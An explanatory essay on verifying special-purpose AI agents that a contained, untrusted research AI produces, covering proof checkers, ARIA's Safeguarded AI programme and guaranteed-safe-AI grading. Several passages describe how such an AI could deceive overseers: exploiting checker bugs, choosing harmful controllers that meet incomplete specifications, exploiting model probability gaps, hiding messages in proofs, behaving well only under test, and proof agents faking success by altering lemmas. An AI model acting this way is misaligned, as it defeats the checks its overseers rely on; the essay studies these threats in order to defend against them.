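# Can narrow AI systems built by automated research be verified against formal safety specifications?

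## Why a proof can be trusted when its author is not

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a written requirement in every case covered by a description of the system's setting. Engineers who design automatic controllers for robots and drones routinely write such requirements, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

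Some AI safety researchers propose a new use for the method. A very capable AI system could do valuable research and engineering, but nobody has a reliable way to establish that such a system is trustworthy. The researchers would keep this AI in containment, with technical limits on what information can enter or leave the computer it runs on. People would take from it only special-purpose agents, which are AI systems for one task in one stated setting, such as charging the batteries of an electricity grid. Each agent would come with a proof of its safety, which a small trusted program called a proof checker would accept or reject. Whether anyone should rely on the result depends on exactly what such a proof establishes, which is easier to see in a case small enough to do by hand.

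### A proof about a battery

A hypothetical agent manages a grid battery. Its controller, the part that chooses the next action, reads the charge level once a minute, charges the battery if the level is at or below 90 percent, and idles otherwise. The specification is a mathematical statement of the designers' requirement that the level never exceed 95 percent. The designers also need a world model, a mathematical description of the setting in which the agent acts. In this model, a minute of charging adds at most 5 percentage points, idling adds none, and customers may draw the level down at any moment.

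Now suppose the level is at most 95. If it is at most 90, the controller charges, and a minute later the level is at most 90 + 5 = 95. If it is above 90, the controller idles and the level cannot rise. Either way, the level is still at most 95 a minute later, so the same argument applies to every minute after that.

Proofs about real agents have the same form. If *f* is the world model, *π* the controller, sₜ the state at time *t* and dₜ the disturbance from the surroundings at that time, then sₜ₊₁ = *f*(sₜ, *π*(sₜ), dₜ). The claim to be proved is that sₜ stays in the specification's safe set at every *t*, for every permitted starting state and every permitted sequence of disturbances.

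Testing cannot establish a claim of that kind, because even a million runs of the controller from different starting levels would skip nearly all the possible ones. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis behind a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), makes the same criticism of the usual evaluations of large AI models. Evaluators ask the model a finite set of questions and estimate from a sample of its answers how often it behaves unsafely. They can find problems this way, but if they find none, they still know very little about how the model would answer other questions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also worry that an untrusted system that can recognise a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

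Still, a test has one advantage over the proof, because it can run the real battery and the proof applies only to a model of it.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Anyone can follow the battery proof. Proofs about useful agents will be much longer, and people who cannot follow them will need some other reason to believe them. Computer science has long had one. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that return a certificate with each answer. The certificate is evidence that the answer is correct, and a simple program can check it, however hard it was to find.

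A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Suppose a program must decide whether every point can be coloured red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, so the user cannot tell whether a bug produced the answer. A certifying program also returns the colouring if the answer is yes, or, if the answer is no, a closed loop with an odd number of lines, which cannot be coloured this way.

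A loop with an odd number of lines proves that two colours are not enough, because the colours have to alternate along it. If a loop of five lines starts at a red point, its points run red, blue, red, blue, red. The fifth line then joins the last point to the first, and both are red.

For a graph that is all in one piece, the program finds its certificate like this:

1. It colours an arbitrary point red.
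2. It takes the coloured points in turn, gives the uncoloured neighbours of each the opposite colour, and records which point gave each neighbour its colour.
3. Once every point has a colour, it inspects every line. If the two ends always differ, it returns the colouring. If some line has ends of the same colour, it follows the records from both ends back to the starting point. The two trails are either both even in length or both odd, so together they contain an even number of lines, and the offending line makes the total odd.

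The checker has less to do. Given a colouring, it checks that only red and blue are used and that every line has different colours at its ends. Given a loop, it checks that the lines exist in the graph, that they form a closed circuit and that their number is odd. This takes a few lines of code, which are independent of the program that produced the answer. The user needs to see that an odd loop rules out a two-colouring, but doesn't need to know the theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd loop. If a bug in the program or a mistake in its method leads to a wrong answer, that answer will have no valid certificate and the checker will reject it.

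The checker still has to be correct. Suppose its programmer forgot to make it check that only two colours are used. A program written in good faith would probably never expose the omission, because it only uses red and blue. But a program optimised to get a "yes" accepted could give every point a different colour, and the checker would then accept any graph.

In this example, finding the answer is nearly as quick as checking it, but in other cases the gap can be enormous. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) cites Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short to state but has a proof of hundreds of pages that few people could audit. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but they concede that many problems have no known certificate and that devising one is something of an art. A more important limit for agents is that a colouring certifies only one answer about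 one graph, while an agent that acts every minute for years needs a certificate that covers the program itself.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, built certificates of that sort for programs from untrusted authors, and Necula set out the theory a year later in *Proof-Carrying Code*. They were working on operating systems, where applications sometimes run small routines inside the kernel for speed. One example is a packet filter, which checks each packet arriving from the network and selects the ones the application needs. The kernel is the core of the operating system and can read and overwrite everything on the machine, so a faulty or hostile filter inside it could do almost anything.

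Under this scheme, the kernel's designers publish a safety policy. The policy for packet filters let them read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. Filters could jump only forward, which guarantees that they finish, and could not use certain registers. A fixed procedure then works backwards through the filter's machine code, instruction by instruction, and computes a logical formula. If the formula is true, no run of the filter can break the policy. The filter's author proves the formula and sends the code and proof together. The kernel recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof proves it.

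That recomputation protects against tampering. If someone alters the code, the formula will almost certainly change too, and the proof will no longer match it. If the proof does still match, the altered code is also safe, so the kernel can accept the filter without checking who wrote it.

Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the checker was about five pages of C. Whoever writes the filter does all the hard work of proving it safe but has no say in the safety policy.

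These programs had only 8 to 47 instructions, and Necula doubted in 1997 that this way of finding proofs would scale to programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that produce a proof as they translate. His doubts predate AI systems that write proofs, but better proof-finding removes only one of the obstacles.

### How a verified system can still do harm

A system that passes its check can still do harm if the proof is unsound, the specification omits something that matters, or the world model is wrong. When the author can't be trusted, unsound proofs and incomplete specifications become much more dangerous, but a wrong world model becomes more dangerous only under certain conditions.

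An unsound proof is a "proof" of a false claim that the checker accepts because of a flaw in the checker or its underlying logic. One such flaw can be enough to let an author prove a contradiction, and from a contradiction any statement can be proved, including that an agent is safe. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which relied on machine-checked proofs, describes such bugs as rare but not unheard of. An honest author would exploit one only by accident, but an author who only wants a proof accepted has reason to look for one.

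The reference manual of Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, distinguishes honest from malicious proofs and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. In its strictest procedure for malicious proofs, the user writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file. A separate tool builds the proof in a sealed-off environment, then confirms outside that environment that the proof checker accepts it and that it proves exactly the user's statement. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which uses AI agents to write proofs about the timing of real-time software, performs a similar audit because an agent may report success after changing the lemma or bypassing the proof. Users don't need to trust the tools that the agents use along the way, but they do need to trust the checker, and in July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) had to repair a flaw that could be exploited even under the strict procedure.

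*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, argues that every proof checker must itself be checked, so the regress never ends. It is right that the regress does not end in certainty. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains more precisely that a safety proof depends on the consistency of the logic it is written in, which is itself an unproved assumption. But a fixed, compact checker seems much safer to trust than an endless stream of machine-written argument, because people can study it or independently write a second one and compare the results. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents build checkers that come with their own correctness proofs. The project also found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers. The objection still has some force, because a flaw in a shared checker casts doubt on every proof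 it has accepted.

A proof can be sound even when its specification is incomplete. The battery specification limits the charge level but not temperature, so a controller that charges at full power through a heatwave can satisfy it. Careful designers leave such gaps by oversight, and many do little damage as long as nothing steers towards them. Strong optimisation makes them more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what people want in normal circumstances may stop doing so once it becomes a target. A hostile research AI could go further and choose, from all the controllers that satisfy the specification, one that causes harm in a way the specification doesn't rule out. The proof checker would accept it because the proof is valid.

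So people have to read the specification. In pure mathematics, it may be one short statement. In a physical setting, they also have to read the world model, because a requirement about outcomes has no meaning without an account of how a program's outputs lead to those outcomes. Dalrymple therefore wants teams of people to audit the world models too, including those that AI systems help to draft.

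The world model could also be wrong. If the battery ages and loses capacity, the same current might now add 6 points a minute, so the controller charges at 90 and the level reaches 96. An honest engineer's proof would have failed in the same way. But the author's honesty matters if the research AI drafted the model, or if it knows of an error in the model and picks a controller that drives the battery into the region where the model fails.

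Small errors in the model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and there is one step a minute, the battery's guarantee for a year is about 59 percent. The real probability may be far higher, since many errors are harmless, but the proof does not establish that.

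### Narrow tasks, and when to check

All of this favours narrow agents. The battery's specification fits in a sentence, whereas a general assistant such as a chatbot has to handle whatever its users ask. Dalrymple and colleagues consider what it would take to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. The proof would need a formal definition of harm, whose edge cases people dispute, and a world model detailed enough to predict what a given piece of advice might lead to. For a special-purpose agent, safety can often be defined for its particular setting, which also gives the human auditors less to read.

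Proof-carrying code does all its checking before the program runs. The standard packet filters of the day relied on an interpreter that checked memory accesses as they happened, and Necula and Lee found them about ten times slower. One of their own filters saved enough time over its first 1,200 packets, roughly a second of traffic on their network, to make up for the one-off proof check.

A runtime check tests each proposed action before the system carries it out. It needs no proof about the whole agent, and monitoring during operation can reveal that the world no longer matches the model. But the system needs something safe to do when the check blocks an action. The packet interpreter could stop the filter and reject the packet, and a battery can idle. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers would need a simpler backup controller that only has to bring the aircraft back to safety.

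Designers can also combine proofs with runtime checks. Necula and Lee observe that a few extra runtime checks inside a program can make the rest of it easier to prove safe. ARIA uses "gatekeeper workflow" for the whole process of modelling, specifying, training, proving and releasing an agent, though some authors use "gatekeeper" for the runtime check alone.

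## Safeguarded AI: a contained AI that develops special-purpose agents

Proof-carrying code let an operating system accept a few dozen instructions from an untrusted source. Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that David "davidad" Dalrymple designed, would apply the same idea to agents that control parts of the physical world, and the untrusted source would be an AI system more capable than any human expert. The programme's two main antecedents are a theory of how AI research might develop and Dalrymple's own earlier, more ambitious plan.

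### AI services and the Open Agency Architecture

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI research could speed up enormously without a single general-purpose agent that rewrites itself, grows more and more capable, and pursues its own goals in the world. He disputed the view, common among safety researchers, that advanced AI would be such an agent. He reasoned that if AI can gradually take over every human task, it can take over the tasks of AI research. Many separate tools would each do part of the work, and the research process as a whole would improve.

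This process would produce services, such as translation or aircraft design. Drexler points out that "intelligence" can mean the ability to learn or the ability to perform, and that one can exist without the other. An expert who could no longer form new memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system during development and then releasing a fixed version of it. A translation program might contain more knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. It wouldn't need any machinery for building AI systems, and because it wouldn't change after release, its developers could test it at length beforehand.

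Drexler relied on testing, human guidance and competition between independent AI systems, and did not ask for proofs. He denied that a system needs a formal specification to stay focused on its task. He conceded that a research process able to build any useful agent could build a dangerous one, and that several services working together might start to behave like an agent nobody had designed. Separating the developer from the product therefore leaves open how anyone could know, if the developer is a very capable AI, that it had put nothing harmful into the product.

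*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (Dalrymple, writing as davidad, 2022) proposed using formal verification to make transformative AI safe. The plan separates three jobs: learning a world model and finding out what people want, planning with that model, and acting in real time. Its precedent was MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model of the game. MuZero's designers didn't need its model to be understandable, but davidad wanted people to understand everything his system learned about the world, and was willing to discard whatever they couldn't follow.

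He thought this was feasible for world models but not for controllers. People can understand the rules of Go completely, but nobody fully understands how the best programs play. So people would vouch for the world model, and a program called a model checker would test the whole controller against it.

The plan depended on four hypotheses:

- People can understand a world model that is accurate enough for the purpose.
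- They can name features of its possible futures that, if kept near zero, make a catastrophe unlikely.
- Checking a trained controller against all this becomes feasible soon enough to matter.
- Designers can limit an agent to a fixed period without its fixing the course of events beyond that period.

If one of these turned out to be false, davidad expected people to find out before deployment, so that the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

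A commenter on the post restated the plan as a test problem: an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else of consequence. Finding a controller that provably does this might be as hard as building an AI whose goals match people's. Whatever finds the controller will also tend to exploit any weakness in the theorem. In his replies to similar objections, davidad says that the very capable system works in the planning stage, where the formal specification directs it. He accepts that his plan avoids the problem of building an AI that humanity could defer to forever, and calls it a compromise made because time is short and the theory is not ready. His reply doesn't remove the risk that the search will exploit a weakness in the theorem, which is discussed below in the treatment of uncertainty.

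The 2022 plan ended with a single top-level controller that might act on a planetary scale for decades. The 2024 programme thesis instead proposes many agents with narrow jobs, and davidad says it makes the earlier draft largely outdated. The research AI that develops these agents need not be narrow. Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model* stresses that an architecture of this kind assigns roles, and that large models of any capability could fill all of them.

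### Too dangerous to release but still possible to contain

In the podcast interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple explains which AI systems the proposal is for by distinguishing three phases of AI capability. The interview is from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

In the first, where he placed the systems of 2024, the main danger is that people misuse AI. Developers can respond by monitoring use and making safeguards harder to bypass. In the last, AI is so capable that it would be hubris to think anyone could contain it. It might discover new scientific principles that undermine the containment before anyone could shut it down. Only an AI that behaves well in every situation would be safe then, and nobody knows how to build one.

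Safeguarded AI is for the phase in between. Dalrymple describes a system in this phase as much smarter than the best humans but not smarter than all of humanity working together at a hundred times normal speed. It might write unstoppable malware if it were connected to the internet, and it might be so persuasive that people shouldn't even talk to it. But people could still contain it if they really tried.

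He guessed that this range spans six or seven factors of ten in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). If effective compute grew tenfold a year, which he called a pessimistic approximation, AI would cross the range in six or seven years. He also recommended "radical uncertainty" about such forecasts. The upper edge of the range seems particularly hard to recognise, since the first sign that a system had crossed it could be a containment failure too fast to stop.

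As Dalrymple read their commitments, most AI companies had already promised to stop if a model proved capable of autonomous cyberattacks, autonomous AI research or dangerous persuasion, because they did not know what precautions would be enough. He proposed that they instead keep the model under very strong containment and let out only formally verified agents, which would be more profitable than stopping.

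An AI in this range could probably also help design its own successor, but Dalrymple rules that out. He wants autonomous research and development, "but not on AGI" (artificial general intelligence). If the research AI is capable enough to improve itself, he argues, it should also be capable enough to develop special-purpose agents for a great many tasks. The rest of the proposal gives two reasons for the restriction: a successor might be too capable to contain, and a general-purpose successor, like a chatbot, would have no particular setting in which people could define its safety.

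Some of the narrow agents would also prepare society for dangerous AI systems that might appear later. Dalrymple's examples include the automated manufacture of monitors that detect new pathogens on aircraft, and software and hardware without exploitable bugs. Others would simply be useful, such as an agent that runs the production of monoclonal antibodies, medicines that are expensive partly because biologists with doctorates have to supervise the bioreactors.

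### Describing a fleet of grid batteries

Another of Dalrymple's examples is a controller that uses forecasts of sunshine and demand to decide when to charge and discharge grid batteries. A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. He told the Future of Life Institute that doing this cost about £3 billion a year, up from about half a billion ten years earlier, because more renewable power makes the grid harder to balance. Batteries can store solar energy at noon for use in the evening, but operators reasonably don't trust AI to control them without safeguards.

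The problem meets most of Dalrymple's conditions for a first application. Experts agree on the science, and small differences in the starting conditions don't make the outcome unpredictable. The problem can be posed at any scale, from one battery to a national fleet, and existing methods provide a baseline. It is hard because it has so many components. In the 2022 discussion, he had already said that he expected the modelling stage mostly to consolidate known science, and that he needed faster-than-human ingenuity for the engineering.

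Suppose a regional grid operator wants a controller for 200 batteries. Every minute, the controller will read the batteries' charge levels and temperatures and the latest forecasts, then set each battery's power. This fleet and all its figures below are illustrative.

First, the operator's engineers need a world model and a specification, which AI systems help them write. The thesis refers to models at or near human level. In the interview, Dalrymple is more cautious and wants systems of roughly present-day capability for this work, because people will have to talk to them. Dalrymple says such systems might extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, take equations from scientific papers, fit them to measurements, and suggest corrections where the data contradict each other. For the fleet, they could read the manufacturer's data sheets and several years of meter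 readings, then propose an equation for how fast a battery warms up at a given power.

The pieces will be written in different mathematical languages. Electrical engineers use ordinary differential equations, while epidemiologists may use diagrams called Petri nets. Dalrymple estimates that science and engineering have 12 to 20 such frameworks. Much of the programme's theory concerns a common language for them, so that an epidemic model could, for example, feed a change in electricity demand into a grid model.

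The specification for the fleet might require that, if the day begins in a permitted state, the probability is at most one in a million that during the day a battery exceeds 45 °C, a power line carries more than its rated load, or the fleet ends the day outside the permitted states. The last condition means the same guarantee can apply again the next day. Dalrymple asks for guarantees over a limited period like this. His sample specification limits the probability that a controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

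A proof that a system meets a probability limit is only as reliable as the probabilities in the world model. Suppose the only danger to the fleet is a sudden surge in demand, and the data suggest that the chance of one on any day is between 1 and 4 percent. An ordinary probabilistic model needs a single number, so the engineers might choose 2.5 percent. If the specification limits the risk to one in a million, the controller could then fail in one surge out of 25,000 and still meet it, because 0.025 divided by 25,000 is one in a million. But if the true chance of a surge is 4 percent, the real risk is 1.6 in a million, which exceeds the limit despite the proof.

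Dalrymple wants the world model to keep the whole range, and the proof to hold for every probability in it. The controller may then fail in at most one surge out of 40,000. Mathematicians call this approach imprecise probability. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that without it, the AI in the box could exploit the gap between the assumed probabilities and reality, and most of the safety benefit would be lost. This is also his best reply to the worry that the research AI will look for weaknesses in the theorem. The approach works only if the ranges are wide enough to include the truth and narrow enough that some useful controller can still pass. In 2022, the commenter with the strawberries said that the plan relied heavily on this step and asked for a small example in which it succeeded. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed that one should be possible.

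### Auditing the description

People approve every change to the model, so nobody has to trust the AI systems that draft it. Dalrymple compares this with code review at companies like Google, where he says three people sign off on every piece of code. A version control system would record who approved each part of the model. For example, one engineer might approve the equation for battery temperature and another the ratings of the power lines. Each part would come with a plain-language explanation, which an AI system could draft and a person would check against the mathematics.

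The importance of that last check is easy to underestimate. In 2022 davidad warned that reading a language model's explanation cannot replace understanding the formal text, because the explanations are often untrue. Auditing a specification is also harder than reviewing code in one respect, because programmers can run their code and see it fail, whereas the proof will still succeed if an auditor approves a wrong battery temperature.

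The auditors also have to notice what the specification leaves out, and AI could help with this more directly. Language models are partly models of how people react, so an AI system could search for sequences of events that satisfy the specification but that people would probably find distressing, and show them to the auditors. For the battery fleet, it might find a winter evening on which the controller has sold all its stored energy by six o'clock and a hospital then loses power. The specification permits this because no battery overheats and no line is overloaded. The engineers would add a minimum reserve and run the search again.

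A search like this can improve a specification but cannot show that nothing is missing, so people still have to decide whether the theorem is the right one. Dalrymple thinks they can, because in engineering, defining what you want is usually much easier than finding a design and proving that it works. This is plausible for batteries, though he concedes that it is still "not trivial".

### Training a controller that someone can prove safe

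The engineers then give the model and the specification to the untrusted, possibly superhuman research AI, which must produce a controller and a proof.

Dalrymple describes the controller's training as a variant of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions in a simulation and learns to repeat those that bring rewards. Training starts with a large general model and produces a neural network that does one job. It may involve removing parts of the network or teaching a smaller network to imitate it. The aim is a network that does the job well and is easy to reason about. If one candidate would save the grid operator £10 million a year but every attempt at a proof fails, and another would save £9 million and has a proof, the workflow can release only the second.

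He suggests two ways to make a proof more likely. The first is to block unsafe actions from the start of training, so that the network never learns a strategy that relies on them. The second is to have the verifier return the case in which the network violated the specification whenever verification fails, and to include that case in the next round of training. Such a case might be a hot afternoon with a full battery and a sudden drop in demand.

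A fleet of 200 batteries has far too many possible states to check them all in advance. Dalrymple therefore expects the released agent to also check each action at runtime and switch to a backup controller if the check fails.

### Searching for a proof and checking it

A separate adaptation of the AI searches for the proof. However clever it is, it does not need to be trustworthy, as long as its cleverness affects only how long the search takes. Branch and bound, one of the methods davidad had in mind, works this way. It splits a hard question into cases until a simple calculation can settle each one.

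Suppose the claim is that no battery exceeds 45 °C when the air is between −10 and 35 °C. Charging warms a battery, but the controller charges more slowly in hot weather. The warming is at most 16 degrees when the air is at −10 °C, 12 degrees at 20 °C and 9 degrees at 28 °C, and it keeps falling as the air gets hotter.

1. The simple calculation adds the hottest air in the range to the greatest warming in the range. For the whole range this gives 35 + 16 = 51 °C. That combination never occurs, but the calculation can't rule it out, so the result is inconclusive.
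2. The search splits the range at 20 °C. The colder part gives 20 + 16 = 36 °C, which is safe. The hotter part gives 35 + 12 = 47 °C, which is still inconclusive.
3. It splits the hotter part at 28 °C. The two pieces give 28 + 12 = 40 °C and 35 + 9 = 44 °C. Every piece is now below 45 °C, and the claim is proved.

The AI decides where to split. A bad choice means the search needs more pieces and more time, but no choice can make an unsafe piece look safe. The certificate is the list of pieces. A checker repeats the additions and confirms that the pieces cover the whole range. With 200 batteries and many quantities besides air temperature, the number of pieces could become enormous, so Dalrymple wants a very capable AI to guide the search.

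It may not always succeed. The original thesis asked for sound upper bounds on risk, like those in this example. After feedback, Dalrymple widened this requirement in version 1.1 to accept estimates that are only guaranteed to approach the right answer as the computation continues, if the method also searches for the worst cases. For some of these estimates, the certificate would be a record of a calculation that uses random numbers. The checker would confirm that the numbers came from a public source of randomness, because an untrusted AI that picked its own could keep drawing new ones until a dangerous controller looked safe.

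This is a considerable concession, because a guarantee about what happens eventually doesn't limit how wrong the estimate can be when the computation stops. Only some of the methods Dalrymple accepts limit that error. An agent released under the weakest of these standards would have much better evidence behind it than ordinary testing provides, but it wouldn't have a proof in the sense of the battery example.

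If there is a proof, the proof checker decides whether to accept it. The checker would itself be formally verified, because people have to trust it. When it rejects a proof, it returns an error message or a counterexample, and the AI can try again.

The checker approves a mathematical function, but the grid operator will install a program that computes it on a real processor, with rounding errors. Dalrymple mentions a tool that would turn a verified network into software with high assurance that the two match, but only as a "stretch goal". Until that tool exists, people also have to trust the ordinary software that does the conversion.

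### Deciding whether to release the agent

Dalrymple proposes that, even when the proof is valid, a deliberative body representing the people affected should decide whether to use the agent. This body would help set the acceptable risk before training begins and would have the final say on every deployment, release or publication. For the battery fleet, its members might include the grid operator, the fire service, and households near the batteries. They would make the value judgements: whether the specification protects the right people, and whether the savings justify the remaining risk.

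The numerical limits in the proof are useful, but they have to be added up over time and across fleets. A limit of one in a million a day allows one fleet a risk of up to about 0.4 percent over ten years. If 1,000 regions each install a fleet under the same limit, the specifications together allow three or four failures on average over those ten years. A body that assessed each fleet separately might approve a total risk it would have refused if it had assessed them together.

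The nuclear and aviation industries already make decisions of this kind with safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence and stated assumptions to a claim such as "less than one death in 100,000 years". Regulators can challenge every assumption. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that he was working with the UK's AI Safety Institute on what a safety case for Safeguarded AI would look like, but did not yet have an answer.

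After release, software would compare incoming data with the assumptions in the proof. If the batteries start warming faster than the model allows, the operators should learn of it before anything overheats.

### What the workflow cannot produce

Dalrymple acknowledges that the workflow can't produce a general chatbot or what he calls drop-in remote workers, AI systems that could take over an office job as it stands. The agents can be fully autonomous, but each does only one thing. He expects that only a minority of economically valuable work can be defined formally, or would be worth the effort of defining. For the sake of argument, he used a figure of 15 percent of the economy.

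He also thinks the approach would be an awkward business for AI companies. A company can serve one chatbot to the whole world, whereas every special-purpose agent needs its own model, specification, audit and decision. He doesn't ask companies to give up chatbots, but he argues that above a certain level of capability it no longer makes sense to deploy a system as one. Verified agents would then be worth having, in his view, even if they covered only part of the economy. When he gave the interview, the workflow was still mostly theory.

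### Why the machine-learning part was to stay secret

The thesis proposes publishing only some parts of the workflow. Dalrymple wanted the modelling language and the proof checker to be open-source, so that anyone could inspect them and rival developers or governments could check certificates from each other's AI systems. Companies that built products such as battery controllers could keep them as ordinary commercial property. The machine-learning methods for training controllers and finding proofs were to stay secret.

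ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* invited people to help found an organisation for this work. It asked for serious measures to prevent leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and even of "most concrete algorithmic ideas". Patents were possible, but ARIA expected most inventions to remain trade secrets, because a patent has to describe what it protects. In June 2025, a call for proposals from Dalrymple's programme compared the arrangement to a secure production facility, in which the frontier AI stays contained and only narrow applications come out. The call let applicants decide how to handle intellectual property but still required a secure environment. It also barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security.

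The main reason for secrecy is that the methods would work for any specification. If the methods can train a controller that provably keeps a grid stable, they can also train one to meet a specification written by someone who wants to bring the grid down. Dalrymple writes that success would make AI accidents less likely but make misuse substantially easier. A leak can't be undone, so he wanted a board to weigh the benefits and risks of each release.

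The methods might also make AI more capable in general. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that AI had recently improved most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can get more feedback by using more computing power. Mechanical engineering had no such feedback. A formal verifier connected to models of the physical world would provide it, and the contained AI would probably become better at engineering. Developers who obtained the method could use it to improve their own AI without adopting the safeguards.

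A certificate is valid whoever found it, so in principle secrecy about how the research AI works need not weaken trust in its products. In the interview, however, Dalrymple wants the proofs themselves to stay inside the containment, because the research AI could hide messages in them, so outsiders could not simply download a proof and check it. He suggests sending encrypted copies to five other computing centres around the world, where different proof checkers would examine them in sealed-off hardware and then destroy them. A government that wanted to rely on another country's battery controller would have to trust that those centres had run the check and had used the published specification.

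## Guaranteed Safe AI and the dispute over specifying safety in the physical world

Safeguarded AI is one of a family of proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI". Their 2024 paper has 17 authors, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two other coauthors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they called provable compliance with human requirements the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues present their approach as one part of a portfolio and acknowledge that there may be other routes to a guarantee.

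Its members want developers of dangerous AI to meet standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they compare today's AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory, fewer than 0.4 percent failed per decade. Engineers can state the load on a bridge and the strength of its steel, but it is much less clear that anyone can write down all the ways an AI system might hurt people, or describe its surroundings well enough to prove that it won't.

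### Grades of guarantee

This kind of guarantee needs a world model, a specification and a verifier, which produces evidence that the agent meets the specification in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

World models range from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no model, and the developers' assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data. A level 1 model is a neural network that simulates the world in a way nobody can interpret. At level 2, machine learning produces a range of possible causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to the ones scientists already use. Human experts have audited every part of a level 3 model, as Dalrymple wants for the battery fleet. A level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification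 holds in every possible world.

Specifications are ranked from level 0 to level 7. Level 1 is a panel of human judges, and level 2 is a text in ordinary language that an AI system interprets. A level 3 specification is hand-written and covers one property that is easy to express, such as the rule that a battery must never exceed 95 percent. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks supply the meaning of concepts such as "pedestrian". At level 5, AI systems write the parts and people audit them, which is roughly ARIA's plan. A level 6 specification is hand-written and covers safety comprehensively. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation.

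"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised trials to fuzzing, in which a program keeps generating new inputs to try to make the system fail. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8 methods also measure how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. The paper argues that a strong guarantee needs level 8 or higher. It doesn't insist on level 10 for formal proofs, since people only need to understand the program that checks them.

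A high grade for one component can't make up for a low grade in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator applies only to a neural network's model of the world, which may be wrong.

### Counting the harm an agent causes

Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The limit could be, for example, 1 in 10,000 for each day of operation.

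For example, a simulator for the battery fleet could sample weather, demand and equipment faults for 1,000,000 days and run each day twice, once with the controller and once with idle batteries. All figures are illustrative.

1. With the controller, someone comes to harm on 250 of the days.
2. On 180 of those days, the same people come to harm in the idle run, perhaps because a storm brings down a power line.
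3. The other 70 days count against the controller, and 70 divided by 1,000,000 is 0.00007.
4. The limit is 0.0001, so the agent passes.

Under the specification, rescues do not offset harm. If the controller also prevented harm on 300 other days, 70 days would still count against it. Comparing totals would be more lenient, because an agent could injure some people as long as it saved more.

A count like this comes from only one sample, so another million days might easily give 60 or 80 instead of 70. A level 9 verifier would have to derive an upper limit from the model itself.

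In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson wrote that advocates of guaranteed safe AI mostly believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0 percent for complex AI software in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may itself contain probabilities of harmful outcomes. The sample specification does, and it allows some failures, so Dickson's criticism does not apply to it. It would be fairer to ask where the probabilities come from.

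### When the data support two models

Suppose the engineers fit a second model of electricity demand, model B, to the same data. It fits about as well as model A but has more evening surges, and under it the controller's risk is 0.00013. The controller therefore passes under model A but fails under model B.

The usual approach is to give each model a weight, called a prior probability, and take the weighted average of their risk estimates. If the engineers give A a weight of 60 percent and B 40 percent, the average risk is 0.6 × 0.00007 + 0.4 × 0.00013 = 0.000094. The agent passes, although its risk is above the limit if B is right.

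An untrusted designer could make this much worse. Consider a controller that causes no harm under A and has a risk of 0.00024 under B. Its average risk is 0.4 × 0.00024 = 0.000096, so it also passes, even though its risk is more than twice the permitted level if B is right. An honest engineer has no reason to look for such a controller, but a research AI that had worked out that B was right and was trying to do damage could search for one. Dalrymple worries about this gap between assumed probabilities and reality.

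With imprecise probability, the engineers don't have to choose weights. The world model contains a set 𝒫 of probability distributions, and the specification has to hold for all of them:

max over *P* in 𝒫 of *P*(the agent causes harm) < 0.0001.

Both controllers now fail. A verifier that has checked A and B has also checked every mixture of them, because the risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the two risks and can't exceed the larger one.

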